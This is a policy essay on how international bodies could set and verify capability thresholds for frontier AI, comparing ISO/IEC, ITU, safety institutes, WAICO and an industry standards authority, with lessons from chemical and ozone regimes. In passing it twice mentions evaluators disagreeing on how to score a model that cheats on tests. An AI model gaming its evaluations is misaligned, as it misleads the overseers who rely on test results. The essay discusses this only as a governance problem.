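The laboratory must meet two conditions. It must use an OECD Test Guideline, which describes, for example, how to dose the animals and what to measure. It must also follow the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which cover planning, record-keeping and the storage of samples and raw data. Such rules originated in the United States in the 1970s, after inspectors found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing company, had fabricated results.

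Each country has inspectors who visit laboratories and compare finished studies with the raw data. Teams from other countries periodically evaluate the inspectors. Several countries outside the OECD, including Brazil, India and South Africa, have joined after passing such an evaluation.

Governments must accept the data but can draw their own conclusions from it. Two authorities can read the same rat study and set different limits, much as EFSA and JECFA disagreed about the human study of ractopamine. This makes the system easier to join than one that requires countries to accept each other's approvals.

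In 2019 the OECD estimated that its chemicals programme saved governments and industry about €309 million a year, mainly by avoiding repeated tests. The estimate depends on how many tests countries would otherwise have repeated. Still, the companies and regulators that pay for the tests have kept the system going for more than four decades.

For AI, saving time could matter more than saving money. If ten countries each needed four weeks with a new model, one after another, testing would take 40 weeks. At the recent pace of progress, the length of tasks AI can complete would double at least once in that time, and perhaps twice.

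| In the chemicals system | What an AI version would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Test Guidelines | A protocol that fixes the tools, attempts, prompting effort and scoring rule | It may be out of date within a year |
| Good Laboratory Practice | Records of the exact model version, settings and transcripts | Developers can change a model without changing its name |
| Stored samples | A preserved copy of the tested model | A stolen copy could be as dangerous as the original |
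| Inspections | Inspectors who can repeat a test from its records | They need access to the model and security clearance |
| Evaluation of inspectors by other countries | The same | Governments would have to show each other weapons-related tests |

An AI version would also need an expiry rule, because better tools keep increasing what the same model can do. A result could lapse after a year, or earlier if the developer substantially changes the model or its safeguards.

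Countries could begin with cyberattack tests, because their tasks are easier to share than those for biological weapons. For the most sensitive tests, countries might accept a signed result and a summary.

### Delegation, public access and stricter states

Some lawyers will object that a legislature may not give its power to a foreign body, and American courts have taken this objection seriously. In 2006 an environmental group argued that the government had to obey later decisions on the pesticide methyl bromide by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer. A federal appeals court refused to treat those decisions as binding domestic law, partly because doing so would have raised constitutional problems about delegating power to an international body.

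The objection is strong against automatic references to the current edition and much weaker against the other methods. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company helps calculate the charge, because the federal regulator remains in control. A national regulator that receives an international AI threshold, considers objections and adopts it by its own decision should be in a similarly secure legal position. This takes longer, but it requires the regulator to give reasons that a court can examine.

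A second objection is that people must be able to read the law they have to obey, but standards organisations often sell their documents. Two campaign groups went to court after the Commission refused to release four harmonised standards relevant to toy safety. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in their favour, finding an overriding public interest in access because harmonised standards form part of EU law. ISO and its sister organisation IEC, which partly fund their standards through sales, later sued the Commission over the release of standards.

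An international AI body could avoid that dispute if governments or a levy on developers funded its work and it published its limits for free. It would still have to keep some test questions secret, but a law could require it to publish everything else a developer needs to know to comply. Developers could not check the secret questions for errors themselves. If a regulator blocks a product, an independent reviewer should at least be able to check them and report any errors to the court.

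Others fear that a common limit will prevent countries from setting stricter ones. This has happened in the EU, where harmonised standards are meant to let products circulate freely. Germany required extra approval for certain building products that already met harmonised standards, because it considered the standards incomplete. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled against Germany, finding that it should have used the EU's procedure for challenging a standard. If the EU put a 64% limit into a harmonised standard, the Court might also rule against a member state that required 43%.

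The effect of an international threshold depends on how legislators write it into national law. They can make it a minimum standard and let any state set a stricter one if it gives notice and publishes its evidence, much as trade law allows for food. Even where the law allows stricter limits, a small regulator may never consider one after adopting the international threshold. But many countries with small regulators would otherwise have no limit, so they would probably be safer with the international one. Negotiating with developers will be harder, because they may accept an international limit only if it replaces stricter national ones.

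## Which body could set AI thresholds

By December 2026, no international body had set a capability threshold for AI. Most public officials who can test frontier models work for a few AI safety institutes, while the organisations that nearly every country belongs to employ hardly any.

The earlier sections suggest six tests for a body that would set AI thresholds. It needs people who can evaluate frontier models, and developers have to give them access. Any WTO member should be able to join, or the body's limits may not count as international standards. It has to be able to revise a limit within months. It should not depend on developers for money or permission. Governments also need a way to turn its limits into law.

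### Four existing bodies

ISO and IEC set up their joint AI committee in 2017. It writes standards for all kinds of AI and has published more than 30, including a vocabulary, the risk management guidance ISO/IEC 23894, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI work. Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard doesn't limit a model's capabilities, so a certified company could release a model that scores 95% on a test of its ability to attack networks.

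Any country's national standards organisation can join the committee. A final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A threshold adopted this way would have a good claim to be an international standard. But the committee has no right to examine a model, and many national delegations include company employees.

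ISO and IEC allow outside organisations they have recognised for the purpose to put a finished specification straight to a vote. SPDX, a format for software bills of materials, became an ISO/IEC standard this way in 2021. The AI safety institutes could try the same with a test method.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 member states, coordinates radio frequencies and writes technical standards for networks. Companies and universities can also take part in its work. It has issued recommendations on AI topics such as machine learning in mobile networks, but no limits on dangerous capabilities.

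ITU can approve a routine technical recommendation about nine weeks after its experts agree on the text. It uses a slower procedure for recommendations that affect regulation, which would presumably include an AI threshold. Its recommendations are voluntary, but the *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy because they lack the resources to write their own standards. It also reported that Chinese companies were shaping ITU's standards for facial recognition. An ITU threshold could therefore spread without a new treaty, and it could reflect the preferences of whoever drafted it.

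The ten-member network of AI safety institutes has the best testers. It has run three rounds of joint tests and issued guidance on automated evaluations, but the guidance does not cover how to interpret the results. The guidance came out about 20 months after the network first met in November 2024, which is quick for a standards organisation but slow given the pace of AI development. Access to models is another weakness, because the American institute, for example, relies on voluntary agreements with developers. The network's membership is also a problem under trade law, because it is a small group of governments that is not open to every WTO member.

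The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess evidence and produce a yearly summary of research that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its 40 members serve as individuals. The Assembly confirmed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, covered AI safety and loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel has no laboratory of its own, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it.

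Like the UN panel, JECFA consists of individual scientists, but it recommends figures. The panel could report that AI helps novices with a certain laboratory task, but under its present mandate it could hardly recommend 64% as the limit on a test. Governments would have to change the mandate or appoint a separate committee to get such a recommendation.

### The developers' own authority

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the companies want to create it without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

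Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to create a standards authority for frontier AI, which would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They are also considering whether it should test models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

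The planned authority is modelled on FINRA, which regulates brokers in the United States. FINRA can fine a broker or bar it from the industry. It has this power because US law requires most brokers to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules. The planned authority would have neither compulsory membership nor a government agency above it, so a developer that disliked a limit could leave or never join. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

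The companies originally planned to involve the government. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a US-backed body in July. According to Stan, the plan for federal oversight stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

The authority would probably have excellent access to its founders' models and enough money to hire good testers. ETV Bharat reports industry concerns that the federal testing centre lacks the expertise and funding to examine the most complex systems. Access and money would help the authority write tests, but they are a poor reason to let it set the limits, because every limit would affect the sales of the companies that created it.

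### China's new organisation

China has set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

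The agreement has since reached 38 signatories, and Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. China was the first to ratify. It is unclear whether enough other countries have ratified the agreement for it to be in force, but members' representatives have already held a first summit in Beijing. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29 signatories.

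RCC, an organisation of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. A threshold could just about count as a technical standard, but members have so far talked mostly about access to AI. At the Beijing summit, Iran's delegation called for affordable computing power and models for all countries and proposed that WAICO set up a department for AI ethics (Tehran Times, *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

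Support for open-source AI could also conflict with a strict threshold. Chinese developers publish many of their leading models for anyone to download, and nobody can reliably add safeguards to a copy once someone has downloaded it. Countries that join WAICO to get these models cheaply may not want it to restrict the models.

The table compares the six bodies. The ratings are judgements, and those for the two new bodies rest mainly on their plans.

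| Body | Technical skill | Access to models | Who can join | Speed | Independence from developers | Route to legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committee | Good on management, little on dangerous capabilities | None of its own | Any country's standards organisation | Usually years | Partial | Trade law, EU harmonised standards |
| ITU | Good on networks, little on dangerous capabilities | None of its own | States, with companies in technical work | Months to years | Partial | Trade law, national adoption |
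| Network of institutes | High | By agreement with developers | Existing members decide | Months to years | Good, apart from access | National adoption, or a vote at ISO/IEC |
| UN scientific panel | Broad, but no testing staff | None of its own | Individuals whom the General Assembly appoints | Yearly reports and shorter briefs | Fairly good | None |
| Standards Authority | Probably high | Probably the best | Mainly developers | Probably months | Low | None yet |
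| WAICO | Unproven | Unproven | States | Unproven | Unclear | National adoption, perhaps trade law |

None of the six bodies does well on every test, and fixing one weakness can make another worse. Developers give a few trusted institutes access to their models partly because few people are involved, so admitting every country would make such access harder to arrange.

### What states have proposed

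The leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the UN on 21 September. It calls for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

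The president of the European Commission signed at the launch, as did leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. By late November, 32 states had reportedly signed (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

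The Call has no legal force, although some press reports described it as a demand for binding oversight. The Hindustan Times article *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the Call does not create an agency or specify any thresholds.

It also leaves open what should happen once the institution has convened the states. Suppose the threshold is 64%, a new model scores 70%, and ministers meet three weeks later. Unless a rule obliges the developer to wait, it may have released the model by then, and if the weights are public, the ministers cannot recall them. Such an institution would need a standstill rule that takes effect as soon as a test result exceeds the threshold.

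Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the international AI body that Norway and Finland have proposed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The IAEA leaves limits on reactor risk to national authorities, but its weapons inspectors use international figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. Inspectors can measure plutonium, and most states have promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons. But AI testers still disagree about how to score a model that cheats, and no state has promised to keep its developers below any score.

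Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that countries should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He also suggested an institution for common technical standards, with ITU and the IAEA as examples (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). In a framework convention, states first agree on principles and institutions and leave numerical limits to later agreements, called protocols. States can join before they know the limits, which makes the convention easier to start but gives them less reason to settle the limits quickly.

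Such conventions have had very different results. Governments adopted one on the ozone layer in 1985 and followed it in 1987 with the Montreal Protocol, which required specific cuts. They adopted the climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with targets for individual countries took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Few companies made the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and substitutes were being developed, whereas fossil fuels ran most of the world economy. AI has few leading developers, which makes it similar to ozone, but governments think limiting it would mean giving up a lot of money and power, as they do with climate.

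Guterres made the latest proposal on 23 November, at a summit he co-hosted in Bridgetown, Barbados. He called on states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports, and to develop it within a year. According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, the framework would combine safety tests, standards and transparency rules, and include independent examination of advanced models and reports of serious incidents across borders.

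Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres wants compatible national approaches, with comparable assessments and common terms, instead of one model for everyone (WAM, 2026). This could make developers' thresholds easier to compare, but each country could still decide for itself what level is too dangerous.

The framework may matter more to countries that have no testers. Gill cited figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Guterres has proposed a fund for AI skills and equipment with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the summit's closing declaration named no donors. Guterres's term ends in December, so his successor will have to complete the work on the framework.

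### The American, Chinese and British positions

Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation to the AI summit in Delhi, said in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports that the United States still signed the summit's statement, which contained only voluntary measures.

Domestically, the Trump administration has chosen a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines for implementing it (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). They are to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These steps could produce useful audits, but none of the announced deadlines is for setting a common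 capability threshold.

This position makes Washington unlikely to accept limits from a UN institution soon. It is more compatible with shared test methods and direct talks with China. The American centre belongs to the network of institutes, and the American and Chinese governments announced the talks in September. OpenAI has also asked Washington to lead work on global standards for AI systems that improve themselves.

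China favours international organisations in principle and has put its effort into WAICO. At the World AI Conference in July, President Xi Jinping called for fair global governance and warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, a criticism of American policy that includes limits on chip exports. China might agree to a common threshold that came with access to technology, but it would probably refuse one that gave the United States a new reason to withhold chips.

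Neither the United States nor China had publicly backed Guterres's framework by the end of the Bridgetown summit. According to Berliner Zeitung, Gill wrote in an article with Renata Dwan that both governments had stayed out of earlier central safety initiatives. Their support matters more than the number of countries that sign on, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models.

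Britain did not sign the Call in September, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency. The G20 has no permanent staff and cannot make treaties, but it includes the United States, China, India and the EU. At its 2009 London summit, it turned a small group of financial authorities into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and a broader mandate. The board's standards are not legally binding, but members commit to applying them and review each other's progress. The G20 could do something similar with the network of AI safety institutes, perhaps within a year or two, although the American government would have to agree.

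France has its own initiative, the Paris Call for AI Security. President Emmanuel Macron said at Bridgetown that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in the signatories' markets. That requirement would put more pressure on developers than the Norwegian and Finnish text does, especially if it covered the whole EU market.

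### Two designs from researchers

The policy brief *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes that the institutes lead the work on standards in one or more groups of countries. Governments would take part mainly through their institutes. The standards would be voluntary, so each country would decide whether to use them in its own law and would face no penalty for ignoring them. Countries could join such a group easily, and the American–Chinese dialogue makes a group that includes both powers more plausible than it was in 2024. However, the arrangement would do little to restrain a government that wants its developers to move faster than everyone else's.

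*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organisation with more power over countries that stay out. It would certify countries rather than companies or models. A country would be certified if its laws and regulators met the international standards, and its regulator would then supervise the developers. The plan excludes military AI, which governments would be unlikely to open to inspection.

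The design is modelled on aviation oversight. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and other countries can restrict flights from those with poor supervision. Under the AI plan, members would ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods contain AI or were made with its help. Members could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

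The trade ban works only if enough large markets take part. Suppose a country makes $100 million a year in profit from exporting goods that contain AI, and meeting the standards would cost it $40 million a year. If certified countries buy 30% of these exports and the country cannot sell that share elsewhere, staying out costs it $30 million a year, so refusing is cheaper. At 60%, staying out costs $60 million and joining becomes cheaper. Each large market that joins therefore makes the next country more likely to follow.

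The EU could provide much of that initial market. The Netherlands, whose prime minister signed the Call, also matters for chips because its company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. But Nvidia, which designs many of the best AI chips, is American, so an export ban without the United States would leave a large gap.

The plan has other difficulties. A ban on imports from uncertified countries could break WTO rules, and customs officers cannot tell from a product whether its maker used an uncertified model to design it. Certification also depends on the organisation being able to tell a strict regulator from one that exists mostly on paper. ICH's surveys suggest that this is possible if someone asks the regulated companies as well as the regulator. But with AI, a government and its only frontier developer might share a reason to describe the regulator favourably.

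### Dividing the work

The work can be split among several organisations, as food safety is between JECFA, Codex and national inspectors. The Montreal Protocol has a similar division. Expert panels assess the ozone layer and the available substitutes, and the member countries decide on the cuts. If they cannot reach consensus, they can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer members. A separate committee deals with countries that miss their targets. The treaty also restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it, which probably helps explain why every UN member eventually joined.

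| Task | Who could do it | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Write and run the tests | Network of institutes | A legal right to examine models |
| Assess the evidence | A new expert committee linked to the UN panel | A mandate to recommend figures |
| Adopt the limit | ISO/IEC, or the members of a convention | Agreement on how much risk to tolerate |
| Verify compliance | National regulators, with visiting inspectors | Security clearance and access to developers' computers |

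Separating the tasks gives scientists less reason to adjust an estimate to win a vote. It also lets a government dispute the limit without disputing the tests. If states refuse to agree on how much risk to tolerate, the institutes can keep improving their tests.

The main drawback is delay. If testing, assessment and adoption each take six months and happen one after another, the process takes 18 months. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time. The bodies would therefore have to work in parallel, and governments would have to agree on the tolerated risk in advance.

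Separate bodies can also appear to disagree because they are answering different questions, as IARC and the joint pesticide meeting did over glyphosate. To avoid this, someone has to write a single question for all of them, and it is unclear who could do that for organisations with different members and budgets. Developers could exploit gaps between the bodies' responsibilities, for example by telling the inspectors that a model's classification is a matter for the expert committee.

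Verification seems the hardest task to assign. A government might let foreign experts read a test report but refuse to let them examine the computers of its leading developer, especially if its armed forces use the same models. Inspectors could start with less sensitive questions, such as whether the model on sale is the one the laboratory tested. They might be able to check this by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the models' weights, without seeing the weights themselves, provided they can confirm what the developer's computers are running.

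### The case for and against a new institution

The best argument for a new institution is that existing ones lack powers they can't get by improving their current work. Publishing better standards won't give the ISO/IEC committee a right to examine models, and Kenya's neighbours can't vote in the network of institutes while it has only ten members. A treaty could provide both the right to examine models and a vote for more countries. Guterres argued on grounds of fairness at the launch of WAICO, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology. By his account, 111 of the countries at the first UN dialogue on AI governance in July had never before been part of an AI debate.

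A new institution would also take years to start work. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and even with American and Soviet support, its statute did not take effect until July 1957. An AI institution would have to recruit from the few experts who now work for the institutes and developers, which could weaken existing testing teams.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, 2020) describes the trade-offs between one central body and several smaller ones. A central body can save effort and carry political weight, but it may also be slow and hard to reform. It must also choose between strict rules that put states off and weak rules that nearly all of them accept. Several smaller bodies can adapt more easily, but states may then shop for the one with the most convenient rules. That is already a risk in AI, where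 Kazakhstan has signed both the Call and the WAICO agreement. The two are compatible today because neither contains a limit, but they might conflict if each led to a different limit.

Supporters of a new body can answer that the delay is a reason to begin negotiations early, and that governments can use existing bodies in the meantime. This is persuasive as long as work on tests continues during the negotiations. If the institutes leave every difficult question to a future institution, they may lose two or three years in which they could have agreed on how to score cheating or how much effort to put into prompts.

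The absence of the United States and China is a stronger objection, but it would limit some of an institution's functions more than others. The institution could not inspect American or Chinese developers without their governments' consent, and its threshold would not stop those companies from using a dangerous model at home. Its members could still keep models above the threshold out of their own markets, so a developer that wanted to sell there would have to submit to the tests even if its government opposed global governance. This gives EU countries, Canada, Australia and others with large markets some influence now. Keeping a model out of their markets would not protect them from an attacker who uses it elsewhere or downloads its weights.
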